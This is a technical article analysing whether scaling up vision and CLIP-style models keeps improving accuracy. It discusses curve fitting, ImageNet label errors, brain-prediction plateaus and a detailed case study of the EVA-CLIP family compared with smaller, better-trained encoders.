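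The drop in scores at the largest model sizes may not be real. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, and the drops at the top of each family are between 0.3 and 2.3 points. The largest drop is for the 30B Qwen3-VL model, the same mixture-of-experts model used in the Jigsaw comparison, so the problem with that comparison applies here too.

The flat curves are better evidence for this view than the drops. InternVL3.5 gained only about two points from a ninefold increase in size. However, all these models score so low that many of their correct answers may be guesses, and modest improvements can go undetected on a test this hard. GPT-5 scored 67.3, against 40.1 for the older GPT-4o, so models can improve a great deal on these tasks. OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from size.

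### Depth and the geometry of representations

Vision-language models change in too many ways at once to show whether extra parameters can harm vision itself. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* instead examines the internals of plain image classifiers, comparing ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16, which have 12 layers each, with ViT-L/16, which has 24.

The comparison uses four scores to measure how close a network comes to neural collapse, a pattern found in well-trained classifiers. In this pattern, the final vectors for images of one category cluster tightly around their average, and the category averages spread out at equal angles.

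| Measure | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within each category (lower is better) | 0.546 | 0.510 | 0.468 |
| Departure from even spacing (lower is better) | 3.420 | 1.679 | 4.173 |
| Match between classifier and category averages (higher is better) | 0.775 | 0.679 | 0.820 |
| Margin between categories (higher is better) | 0.117 | 0.195 | 0.182 |

The claim that ViT-B has better geometry than ViT-L is based mainly on the even-spacing score. ViT-B also has a slightly wider margin, but ViT-L is better on the other two measures, and ViT-B has the worst match of the three networks.

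The proposed mechanism is that ViT-L mixes too much information between patches. The study measures mixing by comparing how well each original patch can be reconstructed from its own vector and from the vectors of all patches. The benefit of using all patches stays below 0.01 in most of ViT-B but rises to 0.031 in the last layers of ViT-L. ViT-L also takes about 18 layers to reach the balance between image detail and category information that ViT-B reaches by layer 8.

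With only three networks, a link between mixing and geometry could easily be a coincidence. The geometry results are a reason to doubt that doubling the depth uses parameters efficiently, but uneven spacing doesn't mean lower accuracy. In the experiments by Zhai and colleagues, ViT-L was more accurate than ViT-B when both had enough training images.

### Predicting responses in the visual cortex

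The clearest plateau appears when researchers compare image models with brains. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* uses eight sets of recordings from macaques and people looking at pictures. For each model, the researchers fit a linear formula that predicts the brain's responses from one layer's vectors. They measure the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new pictures, adjusted for the noise in the recordings.

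They fitted the resulting score, S, with a curve that rises towards a plateau:

S = E − A · (X + 10^λ)^−α

X is the number of parameters, the number of training images or the compute. E is the plateau, and A, λ and α are fitted constants. Adding parameters raised the score less than adding images did, and stopped helping sooner.

The study extends 2025 work by two of its authors, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf, on the ventral stream, the part of the primate visual system that recognises objects. That work supplied the fitting method and more than 600 networks trained at controlled sizes and amounts of data. It had suggested that a network's similarity to the brain can level off and may depend more on data than on parameters. The new study finds the same levelling off across electrode recordings, brain scans and measurements from outside the skull.

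The controlled networks have up to 304 million parameters but were trained on at most 1.4 million different images. Large ViTs are known to need far more images, so this shortage of data could explain some of the early plateau in N. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because twelve other models, some trained on as many as 2.2 billion images, roughly followed the curves fitted to the controlled set.

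The plateau is not a fixed limit on what the networks can represent. When the researchers trained a ViT-S partly on brain recordings, its average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gain is tiny, but it grew with the amount of brain data and mostly carried over to recordings the network had not trained on. Ordinary image training may stop making networks more brain-like at some point, even if they keep improving at their tasks. A flat curve here is therefore weak evidence of whether a larger model will recognise more objects.

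### The strongest current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, 58% of which include an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. These results suggest that size or training has not stopped improving visual perception in general.

Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving the image, most often by misjudging a position, direction or path, or by miscounting. That figure comes from using one of the tested models to classify the errors by cause; a second model's classification gave 72%. Of the main question types, vision was the easiest for people and the hardest for models, which did best on mathematics.

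More reasoning does little to reduce these errors. The team grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and counted a set as solved only if the model answered every variant correctly in all four tries. Lowering the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low cut its score on mathematical and rule-following sets from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on vision sets only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

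These figures overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The figures also show rapid improvement on the vision sets, from 30.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for its successor, Fable 5.2, and from 73.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception is still a weak point, but these models have not levelled off at a common limit.

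The companies don't publish parameter counts for these models, so the results can't show how much size contributed. Product tiers are a rough substitute for parameter counts. On the vision sets, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 26.1%, far below Fable 5.2. But Google's mid-tier Gemini 4 Neon scored 77.3%, while Google's flagship, Carbon, scored 69.9%. The margins of error overlap, so Carbon may not be worse than Neon, but it had no measurable advantage.

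Models from different companies also share some failures. In one set of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three. If models of every size failed the same questions, that would be stronger evidence that size stops helping than a larger model occasionally doing worse than a smaller one.

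## Is the trend a straight line or a curve that flattens?

Over the sizes in a typical model family, a log-linear trend can be almost impossible to tell apart from a curve that flattens towards a floor. People who expect size to keep helping and people who expect it to stop are often looking at the same few scores.

### Why three model sizes are too few

Suppose the accuracy of a model family, in percent, follows this formula, with N in billions of parameters:

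accuracy = 85 − 13 / N^0.3

Accuracy never passes 85%, so the error has a floor of 15%. A laboratory that trains models with 1, 3 and 9 billion parameters would measure accuracies of 72.0%, 75.7% and 78.3%. The table lists these scores and those that larger models would get, and compares them with two curves fitted only to the first three rows.

| N | True curve | Log-linear line | Pure power law for error |
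|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| 3 billion | 75.7% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| 9 billion | 78.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 90 billion | 81.6% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| 900 billion | 83.3% | 91.6% | 87.3% |

The straight line fits all three measured scores to within 0.4 points, and the power law fits slightly better. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is too large to detect errors this small. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error is only 0.2 points, but retraining the same network from a different random start also changes its score.

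Knowing the right formula doesn't help much, because its three constants let it fit three scores like these exactly, with no data left to check the fit. If the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 points lower, the fitted limit would rise from 85% to 98.4%, with an exponent of 0.12. If it scored 0.3 points higher, the limit would fall to 81.6%, with an exponent of 0.48.

### What a floor can mean

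Part of any floor in ImageNet error may come from problems with the labels. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 5,440 validation images with doubtful labels, then showed each image to five crowd workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it, which gave 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. Experts then checked a sample that included unflagged images and found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones, mostly because the image showed two categories. That raised the estimated share of images with label problems to about 20%.

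*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest count of label errors. Seven trained annotators relabelled the whole validation set with suggestions from AI models and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

Many other images are ambiguous. A third of the images show objects from several categories, such as a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also contains a keyboard, a desk and a phone. Even a perfect model could only guess which of these the benchmark counts as correct. Earlier relabelling projects found lower shares of such images, between 11% and 22%, partly because their annotators looked for fewer objects. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that annotators in one of those projects left about 6%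 of the images unlabelled as too ambiguous.

Models can score higher than these error rates seem to allow. A model that was always right by the new labels would match the original label on at most 43,964 of the 50,000 images, or 87.9%, but ViT-G/14 scored 90.45%. This is probably because the training labels contain similar mistakes, which large networks learn to reproduce. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on the mislabelled images for which the crowd workers had agreed on a correction. NASNet-large ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

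Figures published by Volkov and colleagues suggest the same about EVA-02, the most accurate classifier they tested. They replaced the original label with a different category on 4,150 images, and EVA-02 must have given the original label on at least a third of these. The new annotators may be wrong in some of these cases. Still, small accuracy gains among the best ImageNet models may partly come from reproducing more of the dataset's labeling errors.

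Corrected labels also change comparisons between model families. On images with at least one valid category, they raise the measured accuracy of the vision-language model GPT-5.4 from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02 stays at about 91%.

A floor can also come from how a model was trained. When Zhai and colleagues switched to a smaller pretraining dataset, their ten-shot floor doubled. A floor can also be a product of the fit, like the limits of 81.6% and 98.4% above.

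### How the metric changes the shape

The same improvement can look like a straight line or a flattening curve depending on the metric. A common alternative to accuracy is the log-odds, ln(accuracy / error), which is zero at 50% accuracy and has no upper limit. The table shows an invented model family whose log-odds rise by exactly 1 with each tenfold increase in size.

| Relative size | Log-odds | Accuracy | Gain in points | Share of error removed |
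|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 11.9% | – | – |
| 10 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 17% |
| 100 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 60% |

A chart of accuracy would show progress speeding up and then slowing down, while a chart of the error on a logarithmic scale would show progress still speeding up at the end. The scores of the three largest models alone could therefore support a claim that gains were shrinking or that they were growing, depending on which measure was used.

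A genuine floor shows up in all these metrics. In the earlier example, where accuracy cannot pass 85%, the log-odds level off at 1.73.

Switching from loss to accuracy can also turn a smooth trend into a jump. Suppose four models of increasing size give the right answer to a two-choice question probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51. The loss falls each time, from 1.20 to 0.92, 0.71 and 0.67, but only the largest model answers correctly. Over a whole benchmark, these jumps average out only if models start getting different questions right at different sizes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites accuracy's dependence on the model's top choice as one explanation for why the scores of the largest language models have been hard to predict.

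### Choosing a curve by how well it predicts

Researchers usually choose the curve that best fits their results. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) argued that they should instead choose the curve that best predicts results left out of the fit.

Their main example is a ViT-B/16 tested on ten-shot ImageNet. They fitted a power law plus a floor to its error after up to 500 million training images, trying exponents from −0.24 to −0.40. The curves almost coincided, because a steeper exponent with a higher floor can give nearly the same curve as a shallower one with a lower floor. An exponent of −0.24 fitted best, but −0.40 best predicted the error at 1 to 2 billion images. Ten times the data removes 42% of the error above the floor if the exponent is −0.24 and 60% if it is −0.40.

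They then compared four formulas. Three were already in use: a pure power law, a power law plus floor, and a power law that levels off at large scale in a slightly different way. They proposed the fourth:

(error − E) / (E₀ − error)^a = β · x^c

Here x is the amount of training data, E is the floor, E₀ is the error from random guessing, and a, β and c are fitted constants, with c negative. When a is zero, the formula is the power law plus floor. Otherwise the curve can be S-shaped, starting near E₀, dropping, and flattening towards E. This helps when the models in the smallest runs have learned too little to reach the part of the curve that follows a power law.

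Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted each formula to the lower half of the data range and tested it on the upper half. Their own formula predicted best on more than 70% of the 72 image tasks, which covered two sizes each of ViTs, convolutional ResNets and MLP-Mixers. In language, it was only slightly ahead of the power law plus floor on text prediction, and it tied with one of the older formulas on BIG-Bench, a collection of language tests.

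This is good evidence for testing curves on held-out results, but it provides little direct evidence about size because the horizontal axis was the number of images seen. The predictions also extended only twice as far as the fitted data. But within each image family, the larger network had a steeper exponent for data. Chinchilla's formula uses the same data exponent at every size, so it may be too simple for this kind of test.

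### Curves with breaks

All four formulas keep falling in the same general way, so none of them can describe a model that gets worse before it gets better. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed a more flexible curve from astrophysics. It joins several power laws smoothly, and the points where they join are called breaks. With one break it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x / d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

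Here y is the measure of performance, usually an error or a loss, and a is the floor. The break is at x = d. When x is far below d, the expression in brackets is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. If that sum is negative, error rises with scale, as in inverse scaling. The constant f sets how sudden the change is.

This curve gave the best predictions on 50 of the same 72 image tasks, while the formula from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues was best on 10. For a large ResNet on ten-shot ImageNet, the curve's predictions of the held-out errors were off by about 0.7%, compared with 3% for that formula and 13% for a pure power law. The curve was less reliable on Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, where a pure power law often did better for the MLP-Mixers.

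The extra flexibility requires estimating more constants. A curve with one break has six, and each further break adds three. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit does not show that the formula is right.

They also studied whether a break can be predicted. They trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and found that the error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples. To test whether random variation between runs was the problem, they simulated the same curve without noise and still needed points up to about 415. The points before a sharp break therefore show almost no sign of it, so a smooth trend up to 10 billion parameters cannot rule out a sudden change at 50 billion.

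Breaks are especially hard to study when N is on the horizontal axis, because retraining changes the score more than when the axis is the amount of data. GPT-3 is a family of language models in eight sizes, and on some tasks Caballero and colleagues could predict the largest model's published score from the other seven. They say that predictions on many other tasks would need considerably more than seven models. Few vision families have even seven sizes.

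A scaling curve can bend towards a shallower slope without being close to its floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the loss of language models with a floor plus two power laws, a + b/C^c + e/C^f, where C is compute. The term with the larger exponent shrinks quickly, while the other keeps falling slowly. If a chart ends as the slower term takes over, the loss could appear to be nearing its floor even though much of it is still reducible.

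### Choices that change the exponent

Two teams can fit the same formula to the same models and get different exponents. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling, a few of them about vision, and found that most had not meaningfully checked their laws. Over half did not fully describe how they fitted the curve, and only 19 provided code for the analysis. Most of the papers that reported how many data points they used for each law had used fewer than 50. The survey lists between 3 and 29 data points for the CLIP laws of Cherti and colleagues.

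Li and colleagues then refitted results from three sets of language models, changing one decision at a time. They tracked the estimated best model size for a given amount of compute, which depends on the fitted exponents. Leaving out models above roughly 100 million parameters changed this estimate a great deal. So did the choice of learning rate and, in one set, leaving embedding parameters out of the parameter count.

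The starting values mattered too. A fitting program starts from a guess for each constant and adjusts it step by step, so it can get stuck near a poor guess. The team recommends trying many starting points and fitting as few constants at once as possible. Changing the measure of misfit that the program minimises had a smaller effect, though the recommended sizes still varied widely.

Many researchers avoid this search by taking logarithms and fitting a straight line. Li and colleagues advise against fitting this way because it gives too much weight to deviations where the values are small. The straight line also leaves out the floor, and in the example at the start of this section, that omission lowers the exponent from 0.3 to 0.12.

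The scaling exponent for CLIP models also depends on which parameters are counted. Suppose the image encoder grows from 0.1 to 1 billion parameters while the text encoder stays at 0.1 billion. The image encoder has grown tenfold, but the combined model has grown only 5.5-fold. A fall in error that gives an exponent of 0.20 when only the image encoder is counted gives 0.27 when both encoders are counted.

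### Recent work on predicting benchmark scores

The most detailed recent tests of whether benchmark scores are predictable used language models, and their results seem to disagree. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted scores from the model's loss on held-out text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or fell as the loss improved.

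Small changes in the experiment could also change the result. Scores on a common-sense test rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used some of the same training data but a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more successful. At Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed. For each of twelve benchmarks they fitted

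−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

where C is training compute. On multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. This formula produces an S-shaped curve with only two constants. They fitted it to the smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 points, compared with 2.5 for a curve with one break. Each formula was better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the simpler one did at least as well without the extra constants.

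The two results are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe and left out runs that scored near chance, where Lourie and colleagues would expect trouble. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites other work with a similar condition, which found that loss correlates with ability as long as the training data stays the same. That is encouraging for predicting the next size in a family, but not for a family trained on other data.

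The formula used at Apple also assumes that a large enough model would reach 100%. The team offers a version with a maximum below 100% for benchmarks that contain wrong or ambiguous answers, which would suit ImageNet better.

### Tests for a forecast

A forecast should predict the performance of models much larger than the largest one in the fit. In the example from the start of this section, the log-linear line and the true curve differ by 1.4 points at 27 billion parameters, three times the size of the largest model in the fit, and a 1,000-question benchmark could easily miss that gap. At 90 billion parameters, they differ by 3.4 points.

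The forecast should also beat the simplest guess, that the next model will score the same as the last. The driving-video forecast by Besnier and colleagues does, but by less than its small percentage error suggests.

A single predicted score doesn't show how uncertain the extrapolation is. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes most existing methods for this, including the formulas of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and Caballero and colleagues. An interval shows some of the uncertainty, but an interval calculated for one formula assumes that the formula is right. The large MaMMUT model, for example, scored below the 95% interval of its forecast.

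Fitting different formulas to the same data shows how much the forecast depends on that assumption. In the example, all three curves fit the measured scores to within 0.4 points, so a forecast for 90 billion parameters should cover at least 81.6% to 85.0%.

The models used to choose between formulas should not also be used to test the chosen one, because that formula may fit only those models well. Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the largest models from the fitting data to choose the number of breaks in the curve, and they test the prediction on still larger models. A family with four sizes has too few models to form separate groups for fitting, choosing and testing, so its scores can support only a short-range forecast with a wide interval.

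## Does the EVA-CLIP family follow a log-linear trend?

EVA-CLIP is a family of openly released CLIP models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe its largest model, which has 18.1 billion parameters, in *EVA-CLIP-18B*. They write that scaling up the family "consistently boosts performance with no sign of saturation". They plotted accuracy against size but did not fit a formula, so they did not establish whether the trend is log-linear.

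For EVA-CLIP models with at least 1.3 billion parameters, a log-linear trend fits average accuracy to within half a point. But only four models are that large, their training differed, and the smaller models improved far more with each doubling of parameter count.

### How a smaller model trains a larger one

Large CLIP models take a lot of compute to train from random weights, and training often becomes unstable. EVA instead starts from an image encoder that has already learned from a smaller CLIP model.

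In *EVA*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built the first such encoder, a ViT with 1.0 billion parameters. They hid 40% of the patches in each image and trained the ViT to predict the vectors that OpenAI's much smaller CLIP-L/14 computes for those patches from the whole image. This stage needed no captions and used 29.6 million public images, repeated 150 times.

The trained encoder then becomes the image encoder of a new CLIP model, which learns from image-text pairs in the usual way. The process can repeat, with that CLIP model teaching a still larger encoder.

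Starting from an EVA encoder makes training more efficient. In *EVA-CLIP* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2023), a B-sized model that started from one reached 68.9% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet after 5 billion samples, while a B-sized model that didn't reached 67.1% after 13 billion.

The two largest models, with 8.1 and 18.1 billion total parameters, had the same teacher, the 5.0-billion-parameter EVA-CLIP model, and their text encoders started from its weights. Comparing these two models is therefore the cleanest test of the effect of size in the series.

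### Five models and their average accuracy

The last column is zero-shot accuracy averaged over 27 image classification datasets.

| Total N | Image encoder | Text encoder | Data | Samples seen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 1.0 billion | 124 million | LAION-400M | 11 billion | 72.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.0 billion | 354 million | Merged-2B | 11 billion | 75.1% |
| 5.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 695 million | LAION-2B | 9 billion | 78.7% |
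| 8.1 billion | 7.5 billion | 695 million | Merged-2B | 9 billion | 79.4% |
| 18.1 billion | 17.5 billion | 695 million | Merged-2B+ | 6 billion | 80.7% |

Merged-2B contains 1.6 billion pairs from LAION-2B and 0.4 billion from COYO-700M, another public collection. Merged-2B+ adds 20 million pairs from LAION-COCO, which has machine-written captions, and 23 million videos.

The first two models have image encoders of the same size, but the second scores 2.9 points higher. It was trained with more varied data, a larger text encoder and batches almost three times as large. Growing the whole model from 5.0 to 18.1 billion parameters added only 2.0 points. Including the first model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, makes size look more important than it was. A log-linear fit to all five models gives 6.4 points per tenfold increase in N, and a fit without the first gives 4.9.

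Starting from the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the gain per doubling of total parameter count is about 1.9 points for the first increase in model size, 1.0 for the second and 1.1 for the third. The share of error removed per doubling follows the same pattern, at about 8%, 5% and 5%. The gains slowed after 5 billion parameters but did not keep shrinking, which is consistent with the claim that the average had not saturated.

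The drop in samples seen, from 11 to 6 billion, may hide some of the benefit of size. These counts leave out the masked-prediction stage, in which the first EVA encoder processed about 4.4 billion images and the encoders of the two largest models processed 6 billion each, according to the model card that Sun, Wang and colleagues published with *EVA-CLIP-18B*. With this stage included, the image encoder saw about 15 billion samples in the 1.1- and 8.1-billion-parameter models and 12 billion in the largest. The drop is therefore smaller, but it all occurs between the two largest models, where it could lower the measured gain from size.

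Four scores are too few to choose between curves. A log-linear line, a pure power law for error, and a power law with an error floor all fit the last four averages to within half a point. For a model ten times larger than EVA-CLIP-18B, they predict accuracies of 86.0%, 84.7% and 82.5%, respectively. The error floor in the third curve limits accuracy to 83.6% at any model size.

### The trend depends on the test

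The average gives every dataset equal weight, and two volatile ones strongly affect how it changes with model size. The EuroSAT task is to identify the type of land use in a satellite image, and the PatchCamelyon task is to detect whether a small piece of tissue contains a tumour. Scores on both fell between 5.0 and 8.1 billion parameters, then rose at 18.1 billion, by 10.9 points on EuroSAT and 7.1 on PatchCamelyon. These two increases account for over half of the average's 1.3-point gain between 8.1 and 18.1 billion parameters.

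The next table gives the gain in points per doubling of total N, calculated from the published scores. The second row leaves out EuroSAT and PatchCamelyon.

| Measure | 1.3 to 5.0 billion | 5.0 to 8.1 billion | 8.1 to 18.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 27 datasets | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Average of the other 25 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, linear probe | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
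| Video classification, one frame | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Image-text retrieval | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Without the two datasets, the trend is steady up to 8.1 billion parameters and then slows, whereas in the full average the slowdown comes earlier and then stops.

The last increase in model size raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by only 0.3 points, from 83.5% to 83.8%, and linear-probe accuracy by 0.4 points. Smaller CLIP-type models from other laboratories score above 85% zero-shot, so the wrong and ambiguous labels that limit ImageNet scores can't be the main reason for the small zero-shot gain. Accuracy rose more, by 2.1 points, on ImageNet-Adversarial, a set of harder photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

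Retrieval improved by 1.6 points in the last step, more than in the previous two steps combined. The machine-written captions in Merged-2B+ may have helped, but Sun and colleagues did not test the model without them. They did test the effect of the video data, which raised single-frame video accuracy from 74.3% to 75.0%. The 8.1-billion-parameter model scored 73.6%, so the added videos account for about half of the last step's gain in video accuracy. The videos did not change the average over the 27 image datasets.

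Scores fell on four of those 27 datasets in the last step. The drop from 60.5% to 59.7% on FGVC Aircraft, which tests recognition of aeroplane models, could easily be chance with 3,333 test images. The drop from 84.8% to 83.0% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is harder to attribute to chance because MNIST has 10,000 test images. The median gain over all 27 datasets was 0.7 points, about half the average gain.

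### The smaller members of the family

The series of five leaves out EVA-CLIP's smaller models, which appear in the 2023 work. The 2023 and 2024 scores can't simply be combined, because the same 1.1-, 1.3- and 5.0-billion-parameter models average about one point higher in the 2024 tables. Most of the difference comes from Birdsnap, a test of identifying bird species for which broken links left only 2,195 images in 2024. The 5.0-billion-parameter model scored 58.1% on it in 2023 and 77.6% in 2024. In 2024 the team also tried two ways of fitting each picture to the model's square input and reported the better result for each dataset. Using either method alone lowers the largest model's average from 80.7% to 80.4%.

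Three second-generation models in the 2023 results cover a much wider range of sizes. B/16, with 149 million parameters in total, averages 65.6%, L/14, with 428 million, averages 72.6%, and E/14, with 4.7 billion, averages 76.1%. The gain per doubling of parameters is 4.6 points from B/16 to L/14 and 1.0 from L/14 to E/14. Each doubling removes about 14% of the error in the first interval and 4% in the second, so the slowdown is not just an effect of measuring in points.

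Training length doesn't explain the deviation, since L/14 and E/14 were both trained on 4 billion samples and B/16 on 8 billion. EVA-CLIP follows a log-linear trend only among its larger models, not across the whole range.

The 2023 results also show that the training recipe can matter more than model size. The 428-million-parameter L/14, which had a newer encoder and better data, beat the first-generation 1.1-billion-parameter model, 72.6% to 71.4%, despite seeing less than half as many samples. Retraining E/14 with a larger text encoder and 9 billion samples instead of 4 billion raised its average by 1.4 points without changing the size of the image encoder, slightly more than the 1.3 points added by the later step from 8.1 to 18.1 billion parameters.

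### Other families on the same axis

The 2024 tables include three CLIP models from other groups, scored on the same 27 datasets: Apple's DFN5B-CLIP, OpenCLIP-G/14 and InternVL-C. The last column shows the score that the log-linear line through the four larger EVA-CLIP models predicts at each size.

| Model | Total N | Image encoder | Samples seen | Average accuracy | EVA-CLIP line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
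| DFN5B-CLIP-H/14 | 1.0 billion | 0.6 billion | 39 billion | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| OpenCLIP-G/14 | 2.5 billion | 1.8 billion | 39 billion | 76.2% | 76.8% |
| InternVL-C | 14.0 billion | 6.0 billion | 29 billion | 78.0% | 80.5% |

The smallest of the three models is the most accurate, with the accuracy that the EVA-CLIP line predicts for a model of about 5 billion parameters. The line's prediction is close for OpenCLIP-G/14, which was trained on LAION-2B, the source of most of EVA-CLIP's data. However, OpenCLIP-G/14 took 39 billion samples to reach that accuracy.

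DFN5B-CLIP's advantage probably comes from longer training and from its data, 5 billion pairs that a filtering model selected from a pool of 43 billion. It leads EVA-CLIP-18B on FGVC Aircraft (71.4% against 59.7%) but trails it on ImageNet-Adversarial (71.7% against 87.3%). Gains from size slow down in this family too. On a different set of 38 datasets, *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) lists averages of 60.9% for B/16, 66.9% for L/14 and 69.8% for H/14, or about 3.9 and then 2.4 points per doubling of total parameters. H/14 also had the larger dataset, so size alone may have added less than 2.4 points per doubling.

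InternVL-C does worse than the line predicts partly because more than half of its parameters are in the text encoder. Its image encoder has 6.0 billion parameters, which puts it between the image encoders of the 5.0- and 8.1-billion-parameter EVA-CLIP models in size. Based on image encoder size, InternVL-C should score about 79.1%, which reduces its shortfall from 2.5 points to 1.1.

A controlled experiment supports treating the two encoders separately. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained every combination of five image encoders and six text encoders on the same 12 million image-text pairs. The logarithm of total parameter count explained only 31% of the variation in average zero-shot accuracy. For most image encoders, accuracy rose with text encoder size up to a point and then fell. A formula with separate terms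 for the two encoders and a penalty for mismatched sizes explained 95% of the variation in models left out of the fit.

The largest of these 30 models has 497 million parameters, and the harm came from overfitting, which matters less with 2 billion pairs. We therefore can't infer from the penalty whether EVA-CLIP-18B's image encoder is too large for its text encoder, which is one twenty-fifth the size. But the experiment does give us reason to doubt total N as the horizontal axis, even when data and recipe are fixed.

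### Newer and smaller encoders

As of December 2026, EVA-CLIP-18B appears to be the largest openly released CLIP model. Google's unreleased ViT-22B is larger, but it dates from 2023, and Google first trained it on labelled images rather than captions. Newer open encoders are much smaller, and several are more accurate.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) trained encoders with 86 million to about 1 billion parameters on WebLI, Google's collection of 10 billion images. It added captioning, locating objects and predicting hidden patches to SigLIP's matching task. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.9-billion-parameter encoder at Meta on 5.4 billion pairs, fine-tuned it on captioned videos and distilled it into two smaller encoders. The six-test average below covers ImageNet, four of its variants and ObjectNet.

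| Model | Image encoder | Image width, pixels | ImageNet, zero-shot | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 17.5 billion | 224 | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 17.5 billion | 336 | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| Perception Encoder L | 0.3 billion | 336 | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | 0.3 billion | 384 | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| SigLIP 2 g/16 | 1.1 billion | 384 | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| Perception Encoder G | 1.9 billion | 448 | 85.4% | 86.6% |

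At the same image width, Perception Encoder L comes within 0.2 points of an encoder more than 50 times its size. It was trained with a larger teacher model, so this result doesn't show that a small network could learn as much without one.

Higher resolution explains only part of the two best models' lead. SigLIP 2 g/16 at 256 pixels processes 256 patches per image, the same number as EVA-CLIP-18B at 224 pixels, but scores higher on both ImageNet (84.5% against 83.8%) and ObjectNet (87.1% against 82.2%). It processed 40 billion samples in training, compared with 6 billion for EVA-CLIP-18B. The two main runs used broadly similar compute, estimated by multiplying image encoder size by samples and allowing for the half of the patches that EVA-CLIP-18B skipped during most of its training, so on these tests a smaller network with more training was the better use of compute.

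Better training methods also helped. Bolya and colleagues started from a standard CLIP recipe for ViT-L/14, kept the data and compute fixed, and made several changes, including larger batches, a different optimiser and higher resolution near the end of training. They report that these changes raised the six-test average by more than five points. EVA-CLIP gained 6.5 points on the same tests by growing from 1.3 to 18.1 billion parameters.

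Developers of more recent encoders continue to put extra resources into data. In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter encoder on billions of image-text pairs from Facebook and Instagram. When they rebalanced the data to include more examples of rare concepts, a B-sized model's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 65.4% to 72.7%.

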